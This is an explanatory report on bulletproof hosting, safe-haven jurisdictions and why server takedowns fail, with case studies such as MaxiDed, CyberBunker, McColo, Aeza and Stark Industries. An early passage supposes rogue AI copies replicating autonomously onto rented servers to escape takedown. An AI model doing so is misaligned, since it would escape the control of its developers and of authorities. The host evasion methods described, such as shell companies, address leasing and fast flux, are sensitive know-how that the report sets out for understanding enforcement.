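# Safe-haven jurisdictions and bulletproof hosting as limits on takedown, and what they imply for rogue AI copies

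## How a server is taken offline, and who can refuse

On 27 October 2026 the US Department of Justice announced the seizure of Virtualine's domain (*“Bulletproof” website domain seized in international law enforcement operation*, 2026). Virtualine is a bulletproof host, a business that rents out servers and promises to ignore complaints and legal requests. The servers themselves may have stayed up. Prosecutors wrote that Virtualine was still hosting one of the sites at issue, and TRM Labs, a firm that traces cryptocurrency payments, warned that a domain seizure does not by itself show that customers have lost the servers behind it (Kapko, *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine*, 2026).

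A takedown is any action that makes a server, a domain or a network of infected machines stop working for its operator. Most are routine. Nominet, the company that runs the .uk domain, suspends many thousands of names a year on police advice under voluntary arrangements, according to the trade news site Domain Incite. A takedown becomes difficult when the host, or the country where the host is located, refuses to act. A safe-haven jurisdiction is a country that, by choice or incapacity, does not act on foreign requests against certain offenders or servers on its territory. A bulletproof hosting company, which ignores every complaint, can keep its machines in a country whose police are willing to act, and many have kept them in the Netherlands. Officials sometimes use the same term for the company and the country. In the National Crime Agency's *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned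 by the UK and allies*, Paul Foster of the agency called bulletproof hosting itself a digital "safe haven".

The same obstacles could matter for artificial intelligence. A rogue AI copy is a running copy of an AI model that no developer, owner or authorised operator controls, and autonomous replication is an AI system obtaining computers and starting working copies of itself without human help. If such copies ran on rented servers, anyone trying to stop them would meet the refusals that police meet now. The worry rests on three claims:

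- Havens protect crime from takedown.
- Rogue AI copies could shelter in the same way.
- Reaching them would require autonomous action across borders, by software that selects and disables its targets without human approval of each one, and states would treat that action as an attack.

Evidence that havens serve criminals well would not establish that they suit an AI model, since a large model needs far more computing power than a phishing page. Even if copies did find shelter, a slower pursuit in which a person approves every step might be enough.

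### Servers, addresses and networks

A server is a computer that stays on and answers requests from other computers. It may send out web pages, store files or pass instructions to infected machines. Customers rarely rent a whole machine, because software can divide one into many virtual servers that each look like a separate computer to the user. The physical machine sits in a data centre, a building that supplies space, power, cooling and cables. The hosting company may own the building, rent a rack in it, or resell machines that belong to another company.

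Other computers find the server by its IP address, which is a number. IPv4 addresses, the older and still dominant kind, are in short supply, so a new host usually has to lease some from a broker. A domain name is a readable name that a worldwide directory, the domain name system, translates into an IP address. Companies called registrars sell domain names, and a registry keeps the master list for each ending, such as .uk or .com. If a server loses its domain name, it keeps running, and anyone who knows its IP address or another domain name for it can still connect.

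The Internet joins many thousands of separately run networks. Engineers call each one an autonomous system (the term has nothing to do with AI), and each has its own number. Each network announces to its neighbours the addresses it can deliver traffic to. A small network reaches the rest of the world by buying a connection from a larger one, its upstream provider. Regional registries assign the addresses and network numbers and record who holds them.

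### From the customer account to the operator's arrest

Suppose a rented server hosts a page that steals bank passwords. The bank first sends the host an abuse report, a complaint that one of the host's customers is doing harm. An honest host then closes the customer's account under its own terms of service, usually without a court order. The page disappears, but the customer has probably kept a copy and can open an account elsewhere under another name. Partly for this reason, *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners from five other countries, urges providers to check new customers' identity and bank details.

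A bulletproof host does not act on the report. A court or police force with power over the company can order it to disconnect the customer, but the order is only as effective as the officers' ability to enforce it. CISA describes hosts that respond to such requests in bad faith, for instance by demanding onerous paperwork, and Virtualine advertised a plan to move a customer's server to another shell company once an official request came in. Many of these hosts now resell machines leased from legitimate companies, which may not know whom they are serving. The bank can complain to the legitimate company, which is more responsive, but the host then loses only that supplier.

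The most direct way to take a server offline is to seize the hardware. The data centre has little power to refuse, because police arrive with a warrant or its local equivalent and remove the machines. *Dutch police takes down bulletproof hosting hub linked to 80+ cybercrime cases* (Paganini, 2025) reports that Dutch police seized 250 servers in November 2025 from a host that had appeared in more than 80 investigations. They seized around 50 more from a data centre in Limburg on the day of the Virtualine announcement, and obtained information on over 3,000 customers. No link between the Limburg and Virtualine cases had been confirmed when *Police seize dozens of servers in Limburg over cybercrime* (Gore-Langton, 2026) was written. After a seizure, the operator still has its customers, any backups kept elsewhere, and the domain, which it can point at a new machine within hours.

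The upstream provider can make the server unreachable without shutting it down. It decides under its contract with the host, and a court in its own country can compel it, but much of the pressure is private. Spamhaus, an organisation that publishes lists of abusive addresses for other networks to block, also lists carriers and address brokers that serve bulletproof hosts and ignore complaints. Other networks then reject a listed carrier's honest customers too. Arnold (2026), writing for Spamhaus in *Bulletproof Hosting*, says that even the most stubborn suppliers eventually give way, but this is Spamhaus's assessment of its own method and isn't supported by a count of cases. Arnold also concedes that a handful of careless or malicious suppliers is enough to set up a new host. Cutting off a whole network may also disconnect lawful customers who share it, and CISA notes that a host can obtain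 a new network number in two to five business days and move its addresses there.

Every host needs addresses, so address registries are a possible choke point. RIPE NCC, the registry for Europe, the Middle East and parts of Central Asia, is based in Amsterdam and will change a registration only on an order that binds it under Dutch law. Under its *Handling Requests for Information, Orders and Investigations from Law Enforcement Authorities* (2026), police from outside the European Union must use the treaty procedure. EU authorities have a faster route under the EU's eEvidence Regulation, but it covers only orders to produce or preserve evidence. Pawlik (2013), in *Handling Requests for Information, Orders and Investigations from Law Enforcement*, told the registry's members that it had taken the Dutch state to court after Dutch police ordered it in 2011 to "lock" certain registrations, and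 that the court ruled the claim inadmissible on procedural grounds.

A registry keeps a record of who holds which addresses, so even when it obeys an order, it does not take a server offline. Traffic continues to flow as long as other networks accept the route. When EU sanctions apply to a holder of addresses, RIPE NCC (2026) freezes the registration "(not the use)", so the holder cannot acquire or transfer addresses but keeps the ones it has. By July 2026 the registry had frozen or put on hold about 4.8 million IPv4 addresses in this way, most of them held by Iranian organisations. The figure covers sanctions of every kind, so it does not measure criminal hosting.

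Suspending a domain name is easier than taking a server offline, but it doesn't affect the server itself. A registrar or registry can suspend a name at its own discretion, and many do so when police ask. Others want a court order first, and Britain created one in the Crime and Policing Act, which became law in April 2026. According to Nominet's *UK Crime and Policing Act*, a judge must find that the name is used for serious crime, that the case has a British connection (a UK offender, a UK victim, a device in the UK, or unlicensed gambling), and that suspension is necessary and proportionate. The judge must also find that access would otherwise continue, or that stopping it by other means would seriously prejudice the effort against the crime. The first order lasts up to twelve months. Gambling Commission officers have been able to apply for these orders since 30 November 2026 (Tupikova 2026,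 *Gambling Commission Domain and IP Suspension Powers Take Effect*).

Governments can also target a host's payments, though this works more slowly. Sanctions forbid people and companies under a government's jurisdiction to deal with the host, which can cut it off from banks, cryptocurrency exchanges and suppliers. Britain, the United States and Australia sanctioned the Russian host Media Land in November 2025. In July 2026, the EU sanctioned two Russian bulletproof hosts and their chief executive. The Netherlands Public Prosecution Service described these sanctions as a way to disrupt the criminals' business model in *New EU sanctions crucial step in international fight against cybercrime* (2026). Sanctions do not shut down servers immediately. After the EU sanctioned another host, Stark Industries, a different company took over its infrastructure, according to investigators cited in Martin's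 *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering* (2026).

The remaining option is to arrest the operator. Only the police of the country where the operator is can do this, and a judge there decides whether the arrest stands. Arrest is the only step that removes the person who would rebuild the service, but the machines keep running while somebody pays the bills or an associate holds the passwords. Police therefore try to arrest the operator and seize the machines at the same time. In the Stark investigation, Martin reports, the Dutch authorities arrested two men and seized 800 servers in May 2026. The Justice Department named no operator of Virtualine and announced no charges when it seized the domain.

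### Why a foreign court order is not enough

A court can command only those its own state can coerce. A state's right to carry out its laws by its own acts, which international lawyers call enforcement jurisdiction, normally ends at its border. An American judge may rule that a machine in Amsterdam belongs to a criminal, but an FBI agent who entered the building to remove it without Dutch consent would be breaking Dutch law and infringing Dutch sovereignty. The data centre can also refuse to comply, because the American order has no legal force in the Netherlands on its own.

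Much therefore depends on where each supplier is based. American courts can seize any .com or .net domain, wherever its owner lives, because an American company, Verisign, runs the registry for both. That included Virtualine's .net domain. Hosts can also make their location unclear. In *Bulletproof servers causing mischief on the internet*, a message to a mailing list on network abuse, Massar (2024) asked which jurisdiction counts for a host with a postal address in the Seychelles and hardware somewhere else. The registered address may matter for the company's records, but switching off the machine depends on the country where it is located.

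The British suspension orders have limited force abroad. The Act covers foreign registries and registrars, and the government expects to serve most of the orders on them. If a foreign company refuses, British police would turn to cooperation with foreign police and to mutual legal assistance, according to the government's explanatory notes, which Domain Incite quotes. The orders work abroad mainly because many companies are willing to act once they can cite a judge's order.

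Mutual legal assistance is the formal procedure by which one state asks another to gather evidence or seize property. A prosecutor writes a request setting out the facts, the suspected offence and the measure sought, and sends it to a central authority at home, often the justice ministry, which forwards it to its counterpart abroad. Officials there check the request against the treaty and their own law. If they approve it, their police carry out the measure under their own warrant and send back the results. Treaties commonly let them refuse if the conduct is not a crime in both countries or if the offence is political, and the Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime lets a state refuse a request it considers harmful to its sovereignty, security or public order.

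In October 2026, Amsterdam police seized equipment belonging to Autistici/Inventati, a disbanded Italian group that had provided online services to left-wing activists, at the request of the United States. A police spokesperson said that an image of the server would go "straight to America" (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Police quietly seize left-wing activist server for US government*). The Dutch technology site Tweakers reported in *NRC: Amsterdamse politie geeft data Italiaanse hostingprovider aan Amerikanen* that the owners would get their hardware back once the Americans had the data. The request was for evidence, and a state that wants a server shut down permanently has to request that too. The US government says that the group's beneficiaries included Antifa, which the Trump administration has designated a terrorist organisation, but another government might have considered the matter political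 and refused the request.

States that trust each other have set up faster ways to cooperate. Britain's *Crime (Overseas Production Orders) Bill Factsheet* describes a power to demand data directly from foreign providers, available only where an international agreement is in place. Agencies can also plan a joint operation in which each force acts in its own country on the same day. In March 2026, authorities from eight countries acted together against a service that sold criminals access to other people's Internet connections in 102 countries, according to Eurojust's *Servers used for cybercrime around the world taken down* (2026). All of these routes work only if the state where the server is located is willing to help.

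States use extradition to obtain suspects from other countries, much as they use legal assistance to obtain evidence and property. The requesting state sends a warrant and a summary of its case, police in the other country arrest the suspect, and a court there reviews the request. The court usually checks whether the conduct is a crime in both countries and whether the suspect would get a fair trial. In many countries a minister makes the final decision. Many states will not extradite their own citizens, and Russia's constitution forbids it. A Russian operator under US indictment can therefore live openly at home for years, and risks arrest mainly when travelling to a country that extradites to the United States.

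### Three kinds of refusal

A host that refuses to take a server offline is a private business making a commercial choice, and its refusal doesn't bind anyone else. Police can still seize the server, and carriers can disconnect it. Dutch police, for example, seized a bulletproof host's servers from a data centre in Limburg.

A state that refuses to act is a harder obstacle, because it controls the only officers who could lawfully enter the building. If the host, the data centre and the operator are all on its territory, its refusal protects all three. Outsiders can then act only against the parts of the chain that lie abroad, such as a foreign upstream provider, a domain under a foreign registry, or payments that pass through foreign banks. The operator could also be arrested while travelling abroad.

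A state may be unable to act because it has no investigators who can identify the right machine, no law that makes the conduct an offence, or no control over the territory where the data centre is. Training, money or a joint operation can change that, but they would not help if the government has decided to protect its hosts.

A foreign prosecutor will find these cases hard to tell apart, because no reply comes whether a ministry has shelved the request or has nobody competent to read it. Ordinary legal caution can also look like obstruction. RIPE NCC, for example, refuses when an American police officer asks it to change a registration, but complies when a Dutch court orders the same change. A bulletproof host imitates this caution by demanding more and more documents, and the difference shows only when someone sends it a valid order.

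## How bulletproof hosts stay online, from seized records and network measurements

A host that ignores an abuse report may be protecting a criminal customer, or it may be badly run. *Behind the Curtain* (2025), a study of how ordinary hosting companies handle warnings about security flaws, found that most companies receive the warnings but often give them low priority. Only a minority check the security of their customers' systems. Some use hardware run by a supplier and depend on the supplier's tools to monitor it. Outsiders who label a network bulletproof are therefore inferring intent from a long pattern of behaviour, as Censys acknowledges in *Hiding in Plain Sight*. A host's own records are much better evidence, and police have sometimes seized them.

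### The MaxiDed records

In May 2018 Dutch and Thai police shut down MaxiDed, a large bulletproof host, and seized its servers. Two men, allegedly its owner and its administrator, were taken into custody. Dutch investigators restored the company's customer database and gave researchers access to it. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) reconstructs the business from January 2011 until it closed, using the database's records of 56,113 server offers, 66,886 orders and 64,602 payments. Two of the paper's co-authors worked in the investigators' police unit.

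Criminals might falsify their own books, so the researchers looked for signs of tampering. The database was consistent with a police wiretap that had run on the company's server for over two years, and with archived copies of its web shop. But only 17 of 31 payments matched records from the online payment service WebMoney, perhaps because the police had obtained records for a single account.

MaxiDed ran a web shop in which 14 outside merchants offered servers belonging to legitimate hosting companies. It owned no network or IP addresses itself. For each server, the merchant ticked the kinds of abuse they would tolerate, such as spamming tools or counterfeit pharmacies, and added a markup. When a customer paid, the merchant rented the server and handed it over, and MaxiDed kept 20% of the price. Customers never learned that the merchants existed. In most cases, the hosting companies had no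 reseller agreement with the merchants and had rented them the servers at retail.

The arrangement spread the risk. Merchants dealt with the hosting companies and risked losing their accounts with them, while MaxiDed found customers and handled their payments. Customers paid in advance and got no refund if the hosting company switched off their server. MaxiDed asked one customer for a $300 "abuse fee" to restore a server shut down after complaints.

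The servers themselves had little protection. Hosting companies cut off 15% to 23% of the abuse-tolerating servers before the lease ran out, depending on the type of abuse, compared with about 16% of the servers that MaxiDed sold for ordinary use (some customers abused those too). Customers coped by renting for short periods. The typical lease for the riskiest activities was 31 days, versus about 90 for ordinary use, and a customer who lost such a server typically lost six paid days. Noroozian and colleagues think "bulletproof" is the wrong word for this business and suggest "agile abuse enabler".

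MaxiDed therefore sold its customers cheap replacements for whatever they lost. This suits phishing pages and command servers (machines that send instructions to infected computers), because customers can move either one in an afternoon.

### Prices, profit and weak points

The markup for allowing abuse was smaller than most observers had assumed. The median monthly price of a whole physical server was $146 if the offer allowed abuse and $95 if it didn't. For virtual servers, the figures were $35 and $25. The markup of 40% to 54% had to cover both the merchant's margin and MaxiDed's fee. The riskiest category of offers let customers forge the source address of their traffic, as many flooding attacks require. Its median price was $174, about three and a half times that of an offer that allowed no abuse.

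Merchants listed 14,931 abuse-tolerating offers over the seven years but found buyers for only about a fifth of them. MaxiDed took in $3.4 million from 6,782 paying customers. After paying merchants and hosting companies, it had about $280,000 left to cover wages, offices and equipment. The owners also ran DepFile, a file-sharing site and a major hub for child sexual abuse material, on servers rented through MaxiDed. DepFile made $4.4 million in profit, but the owners left about $400,000 of its bills to MaxiDed unpaid.

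Noroozian and colleagues went through the places where outsiders might have broken the business:

- **Hosting companies.** MaxiDed's servers came from 394 of them. Fifteen supplied half of the abuse-tolerating servers sold, but the two leading merchants had only five of those fifteen in common, and hundreds of alternatives were available.
- **Merchants.** Two merchants listed 89% of the abuse-tolerating offers and made about 70% of the sales. Removing them would have hurt, but nobody outside the company could see who they were.
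- **Payments.** PayPal became hard for MaxiDed to use in 2015, and the company abandoned it in early 2018. By then it was taking Bitcoin and had added eight other cryptocurrencies.
- **Operating costs.** With margins this thin, a small rise in costs might have made the business unsustainable.
- **The platform itself.** Seizing it worked, but such operations are rare and hard to repeat, and the merchants could take their stock to another marketplace.

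Owners who use a host to support a profitable crime may tolerate losses on it for years, which weakens the argument about costs. By the paper's figures, MaxiDed lost about $306,000 in 2017 and stayed open. Noroozian and colleagues speculate that its owners valued it mainly as a source of cheap, low-risk servers for DepFile.

### CyberBunker

CyberBunker was an older type of host, one that owns its building and its IP addresses. From 2013 it operated in a former NATO bunker in Germany. It promised to keep servers online "no matter what", unless they hosted child pornography or anything related to terrorism. About 600 police officers raided it in September 2019.

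Kopp, Strehle and Hohlfeld (2021), in *CyberBunker 2.0*, studied the host from the outside. They began with three domains that prosecutors had described as drug shops and traced the IP addresses those domains had used to three blocks of addresses. They then searched weekly lookups of about 200 million domains from 2016 to 2019 for every domain that pointed into those blocks. They found 1,159 domains on 207 addresses, with nearly 70% of the domains on 18 of those addresses.

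Archived copies survived for 468 of the sites. The largest group was 152 blogs filled with automatically generated text to attract visitors. Another 189 were a mix of parked domains, error pages and pages the researchers could not classify, and 70 were shops selling drugs, fakes or other goods. These numbers understate the criminal business because a survey of ordinary domain names misses darknet sites, including Flugsvamp, a market that prosecutors said handled about 90% of Sweden's online drug trade.

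The researchers also had samples of CyberBunker's traffic from a large Internet provider and from an exchange where networks pass traffic to one another. Machines in the bunker were probing routers across the equivalent of 88,000 blocks of 256 addresses for a security flaw. Many of the web packets leaving the bunker were also of an unusual size, which could mean they came from servers commanding botnets, sets of infected machines under common control. The samples run from 17 June to 29 July 2019, before the raid, so Kopp and colleagues cannot tell whether the botnets then fell silent or found new command servers. A separate forensic study of the same addresses after the raid confirmed that CyberBunker had housed command servers for several botnets.

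### Attempts to detect such hosts from outside

Hosts that run their own networks, like CyberBunker, should be the easiest to find. In *ASwatch*, Konte, Perdisci and Feamster (2015) described a system that looks for them using only the routes that networks announce to one another. They reasoned that the operators of a network devoted to crime try to evade detection and keep changing its connections, so its routes should be short-lived and its upstream providers should change unusually often. These patterns can appear before anyone has recorded an attack.

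ASwatch detected up to 93% of known malicious networks and wrongly flagged 5% of legitimate ones. Over nearly three years of data, it found about 72% of the observable malicious networks, while CIRCL's BGP Ranking, which scores networks by the abuse others report from them, found 34%, according to a passage of the paper quoted in CIRCL's *BGP Ranking used as key evaluation reference in an international academic paper* (2015). Alrwais, Liao and colleagues noted in *Under the Shadow of Sunshine* (2017) that ASwatch had only 15 confirmed malicious networks to work with. A 5% error rate is also high for a system meant to scan the whole Internet. Across the roughly 42,000 networks that BGP Ranking covered at the time, it would wrongly flag about 2,100. Konte and colleagues offered ASwatch as a complement to other defences.

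CyberBunker would probably have escaped it. Kopp and colleagues checked routing records archived every eight hours from June 2013 to September 2019. They found no changes in CyberBunker's upstream providers, and so no sign that pressure had forced it to switch.

By 2016 few criminals were using dedicated networks. Alrwais and colleagues checked about 30,000 blocklisted addresses from three days in July of that year and found only 50, or 0.17%, in networks with reputations bad enough to count as bulletproof. The rest belonged to legitimate providers, many of which had passed the addresses on to someone else.

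Alrwais and colleagues tried to detect those smaller rented blocks. A provider that assigns a block of addresses to a reseller is supposed to record this in Whois, the public registration database. The researchers collected 25 snapshots of Whois over eight months and combined them with records of which domain names had pointed to which addresses. They then trained a program to separate malicious blocks from clean ones by 14 features, including the age of the block, the share of its addresses in use, and how quickly domain names came and went.

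In tests on labelled examples held back from training, the program found 98% of the malicious blocks, and only 1.5% of its alarms were false. In a harder test, it recognised a third of the 21 blocks containing servers the team bought or borrowed from bulletproof hosts. Some of the misses are excusable, since one rented address does not make a whole block criminal, and one of the blocks belonged to Amazon. But the team concedes that its labelled examples, which came largely from Spamhaus's lists, probably overrepresented notorious cases that were easy to label. A version trained on different examples caught two thirds of the blocks with purchased servers but raised more false alarms.

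The program was also slow, taking 130 days on average to flag a block it hadn't caught in the first snapshot. Blocks that providers withdrew had lasted 120 days on average, so many would have been gone before the program flagged them. It still flagged 39,000 blocks in 3,200 networks, and about 50 networks held more than half of those blocks.

The method also relied on providers keeping Whois records accurate. Noroozian and colleagues later used the MaxiDed database to check this, sampling ten abuse-tolerating servers at each of 22 reputable hosting companies. Only 24% had a Whois record showing that the address had passed to anyone else, and none of the records named MaxiDed.

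Both detectors are now outdated. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (2026) ranks networks by the number of attack domains they host, and large cloud and content-delivery companies dominate the ranking. Defenders can't block these networks outright because too many lawful sites share them. The ranking can also misidentify the host, because a content-delivery company relays traffic for websites whose servers are elsewhere. The address a visitor sees may belong to Cloudflare while the server behind it is at a bulletproof host.

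### Resellers, leased addresses and new names

The bulletproof hosts in these studies combined a few ordinary business arrangements, the most important of which is reselling. Many cheaper providers leave abuse complaints to their resellers, and becoming a reseller is easy. Alrwais and colleagues applied to two hosting companies under an invented name and had servers within days. One company checked the phone number by text message, and the other called, mostly to pitch its services.

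Leasing lets a host discard addresses once blocklists make them useless. In three of Alrwais and colleagues' purchases, the bulletproof host moved them to new addresses after the old ones were blocklisted. Criminal sites also survive by moving. The researchers tracked 1.6 million hostnames that moved between malicious address blocks and lasted 6.7 months on average. The abandoned addresses go back on the market, and Arnold reports that some brokers lease them to unsuspecting honest businesses, apparently to pressure Spamhaus into removing the listing. Hosts can also trade addresses among their own companies. The Hacker News quotes a report on three Ukrainian networks and one Seychelles-based network that often exchanged address blocks with one another to evade blocklists.

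A shell company lets a host appear to a registry or data centre as a new customer with no history, and the old name can take the blame. Alrwais and colleagues found that holders of malicious address blocks had an average of eight Whois entries each. They also examined one large hosting company that moved addresses among subsidiaries with their own names and network numbers. Their program flagged only 44 of the company's roughly 7,000 blocks, and they could not tell whether it intended to hide anything. Arnold describes carriers that also set up decoy Internet providers, so that they can keep serving bulletproof hosts without exposing their main brand.

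### The company in one country, the machines in another

MaxiDed was legally based in Dominica, a Caribbean island state, but its servers were elsewhere. Noroozian and colleagues estimated the servers' locations from IP addresses and found that most of the abuse-tolerating ones were in Moldova, followed by Russia, the United States, Ukraine and the Netherlands. Dominica was not among the top 20 countries. Of the five leading locations, only Russia has not joined the Convention on Cybercrime, so foreign police have a formal channel for requests in the other four.

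A host has commercial reasons to register its company in one country and keep its servers in another. Registration needs only paperwork, so the owner can choose a country where officials ask few questions. Customers care about a server's connection and location. When one of the researchers, before the takedown, posed as a customer who wanted to run malware and botnet command servers and asked whether MaxiDed had anything in the United States or the EU, the operator sent several offers.

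According to Arnold, bulletproof hosts increasingly register shell companies in the United Kingdom and certain US states. They used to prefer Belize, Panama or the Seychelles. The change puts the company within reach of British or American courts, though a shell may have little for them to seize. The hosts take more trouble to hide the hardware than the company. A data centre's network connection can reveal where a customer's machines are, so some hosts send their traffic through a remote service that filters out flooding attacks and hides the machines' location.

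Much "offshore" hosting therefore runs on machines that police in a cooperating state could lawfully seize once they have found the building and gathered enough evidence for a warrant. This can take years, and CyberBunker operated in Germany for six. Recorded Future's *Malicious Infrastructure Finds Stability with aurologic GmbH* describes malicious networks that depend on the German company aurologic for their connections, and adds that many upstream providers intervene only when the law compels them.

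### Fragmentation since 2025

For years a handful of Russian-speaking operators with a reputation for reliability dominated the market. Their position weakened between July 2025 and July 2026, according to Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026). Governments sanctioned Aeza and Media Land, and another leading host, ccweb, appears to have stopped taking customers from the open market. In April 2026 the service run by Media Land's Alexander Volosovik, known online as Yalishanda, went down for several days, and a criminal forum banned him. Intel 471, a company that monitors criminal forums, found a court record showing that a Moscow court had placed him under house arrest in a financial case.

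Smaller sellers entered the market, including one of Yalishanda's alleged resellers, who opened a competing service at $80 per domain name and promised better uptime. Another new service used some of the same infrastructure, so its operator may have been an associate or only a customer. Both sell "fast flux", in which a domain name points to a constantly changing set of relay machines that hide the real server. Yalishanda had rented relays from 19 hosting companies, a supply chain much like MaxiDed's.

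Intel 471 followed 2,240 domains that had used Yalishanda's service before it failed. In June 2026, 1,439 were still active, and 1,156 of those still ran on machines known to be Yalishanda's. Someone else may have been maintaining the system, or it may have kept running unattended. Of the domains that had moved, 84 went to Cloudflare, more than to any other company. The fall from 2,240 to 1,439 is hard to interpret, because phishing domains rarely last long under any host and Intel 471 gives no comparison group.

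A market of small sellers gives police no single platform to seize. However, Intel 471 expects the newcomers to be less careful than the veterans, which would make them easier to map and disrupt.

### The hosts that nobody caught

Researchers can study MaxiDed's accounts because its owners lost control of them, and a host that avoids arrest for longer may run a different business. MaxiDed advertised on the open web and sold mostly to customers who wanted low prices. Sellers on underground forums quoted Alrwais and colleagues an average of $250 a month for a virtual server to run a botnet, and one wanted $650 for a physical server with protection against Spamhaus listings. If hosts that sell discreetly typically charge such prices, MaxiDed's thin margins are weak evidence of how much pressure those hosts could withstand.

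Yalishanda is a clear counterexample. It had been among the most popular bulletproof hosts for at least a decade when KrebsOnSecurity (2019) profiled it, a year after MaxiDed's takedown, and it continued for almost seven more years. Better engineering might explain its survival, and so might its operator living in Russia, beyond the reach of the police forces that wanted him. MaxiDed's records cannot distinguish between these explanations, and they do not cover any host discreet enough that neither researchers nor police have learned its name.

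## Case histories and before-and-after studies of takedowns

Takedowns provide a different kind of evidence than a host's business records do. Each one removes part of the host's business, such as its connection, name, suppliers or machines, which the operator must then replace or do without. The time this takes is a rough measure of how much the part mattered.

### McColo and the return of spam

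McColo, a California hosting company, rented servers to fake pharmacies, sites with child sexual abuse images and botnet operators. Whoever controlled it worked from Moscow, according to Spamhaus' *Another one bytes the dust*. Spamhaus had been warning about the company for several years.

*How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) recounts how McColo's two upstream providers stopped serving it after seeing the results of a Washington Post investigation into its customers. The whole company dropped off the Internet on 11 November 2008. Six major botnets lost contact with their command servers, and the infected machines stopped sending spam.

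Four days later McColo bought a connection through a reseller of the European network Telia. The infected machines began sending spam again, because the servers and the botnets were intact and had lacked only a link between them. The spam stopped when Telia cancelled the connection a few hours later.

Estimates of the fall in spam differ widely. Google (2009) measured a drop of 70%, and Spamhaus a drop of about 60% in attempted deliveries, while other observers reported drops of 5% to 90%. Spamhaus thought the low figures came from mail systems that already refused connections from blocklisted machines and so had never counted most botnet spam. Clayton found similar distortions in seven weeks of mail at a British Internet provider with about 150,000 customers. A filter that rejected messages to nonexistent addresses discarded up to 900,000 messages on some days before the shutdown, but only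 about 50,000 a day afterwards. Rejections based on blocklists also fell by more than spam as a whole.

By January 2009 spam had risen 156% since November, which would put it at about three quarters of its old level if it had first fallen by 70%. By the second half of March it had returned to its pre-shutdown level, according to Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009). DiBenedetto, Massey and colleagues (2009), in *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown*, found that 87% of the regions that sent spam had seen some reduction, but that the total volume had still recovered.

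The disconnection therefore set botnet operators back by about four months. They probably spent part of that time infecting new machines, since the old ones were looking for command servers at addresses that no longer responded. Many of those servers had already moved once, from Atrivo, an American host that had gone offline a few weeks earlier. Spamhaus reported that within days of McColo's disconnection, operators were moving several of them to Russia.

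Later disconnections achieved less than McColo's. Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010) reports that spam recovered in under a month after the host 3FN went offline in 2009, and in two days after Real Host did. McColo was an unusually good target because six botnets depended on it. Google suspected that spammers had since built sturdier botnets to avoid a repeat, and by 2010 defenders had begun targeting the botnets instead of their hosts.

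### Aeza moves to a new company

On 1 July 2025 the United States sanctioned Aeza Group, a bulletproof host in St Petersburg, along with its British branch, two Russian subsidiaries and four of its leaders. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft*, Aeza's customers included a ransomware group, sellers of password-stealing software and BlackSprut, a Russian darknet drug market. Russian police had already arrested two of Aeza's owners over BlackSprut, and a third owner was running the company in their absence.

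American sanctions freeze the target's property in the United States and automatically cover any company at least half owned by sanctioned people. A front company with a different owner on paper is not covered until officials discover the connection or list the company by name.

Silent Push, a security firm that tracks criminal infrastructure, found that some of Aeza's addresses soon moved to Hypercore, a company registered in Britain. Hypercore received a new network number on 10 July, and blocks of addresses from one of Aeza's two networks began moving there on 20 July, 19 days after the sanctions. Hypercore's network already held more than 2,100 addresses, which was unusually fast growth for a new network. Silent Push could not tell whether Hypercore was Aeza under another name or a close ally that had taken over the addresses.

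American and British officials concluded that Hypercore was a front for Aeza. They sanctioned it on 19 November 2025, along with Aeza's new director and two more front companies, in Serbia and Uzbekistan, according to The Record's *US, allies sanction Russian bulletproof hosting services for ransomware support*. The sanctions on Media Land, Yalishanda's company, came the same day and also covered its sister company ML Cloud.

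Governments took four months to list Hypercore, although Silent Push noticed the move on the day it began. Aeza needed less than three weeks to prepare its new network. If those times are typical, a host that can register companies cheaply will usually be ahead of the governments listing them.

In Australia, dealing with a listed host can lead to up to ten years in prison, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. But such penalties are little threat to a Russian data centre that does no business in the West.

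It is hard to tell how much the sanctions hurt either host. Aeza had to rebuild part of its network and hide its connection with the old one, which must have hurt it somewhat. Media Land failed in April 2026, five months after it was sanctioned, but the Moscow case against its operator could equally explain the failure. Martin reports that American prosecutors have separately charged three alleged Media Land operators over about $62 million in losses to victims.

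### Stark Industries, from sanctions to a raid

Stark Industries also changed its name after sanctions, but its servers were in the Netherlands. The fullest account is a vendor's blog post, NameOcean's *When a Rebrand Isn't Enough* (2026), and readers should treat its details with some caution. According to the post, two brothers from Transnistria, a breakaway region of Moldova, set up the company in February 2022 to give resellers a neutral name, so that nobody could trace addresses back to the brothers' older business, PQ Hosting. After the EU sanctioned Stark in May 2025, the brothers transferred the business to a Dutch company, WorkTitans, which traded as THE.Hosting.

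Researchers found that connections to the old and new networks had matching technical traits. Separate servers with the same software and settings can also produce matching traits, so the match does not confirm that the machines were the same, although NameOcean treats it as confirmation. However, Dutch investigators also said that another company had taken over Stark's infrastructure.

The business continued for a year, until the Dutch arrests and server seizures of May 2026. According to NameOcean, the charges were brought under the Dutch Sanctions Act for providing infrastructure to a sanctioned company. If so, the EU's listing did eventually matter, by making it a crime in the Netherlands to serve Stark rather than by cutting off Stark's supplies. Dutch investigators could then use their ordinary powers against people and machines on Dutch soil. The same listing would have done little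 if the servers had been in Russia.

A year is a long time for a host to stay up after a government has publicly named it. In an earlier case, the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned the Russian host Zservers in February 2025, and Dutch police seized 127 of its servers the same week, as Martin reports. That left Zservers little time to move those machines to another company.

### NetNut and two million home devices

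NetNut sold access to residential proxies rather than bulletproof hosting. Residential proxies are devices in ordinary homes that relay a customer's traffic so that it seems to come from the household. NetNut's owner, Alarum Technologies, is an Israeli company listed on Nasdaq.

On 19 June 2026 three security firms reported that the devices used by NetNut, a proxy service, belonged to a botnet called Popa. The botnet contained at least two million machines, many of them cheap TV streaming boxes, and the machines' owners had given little or no consent. Alarum, NetNut's parent company, disputed that NetNut was a botnet and reserved the right to sue. *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet* (Krebs, 2026) reports that about two weeks later the FBI seized hundreds of domains tied to the service, with help from Google and other companies. Google also closed accounts NetNut had used to control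 devices and disabled apps that carried its software.

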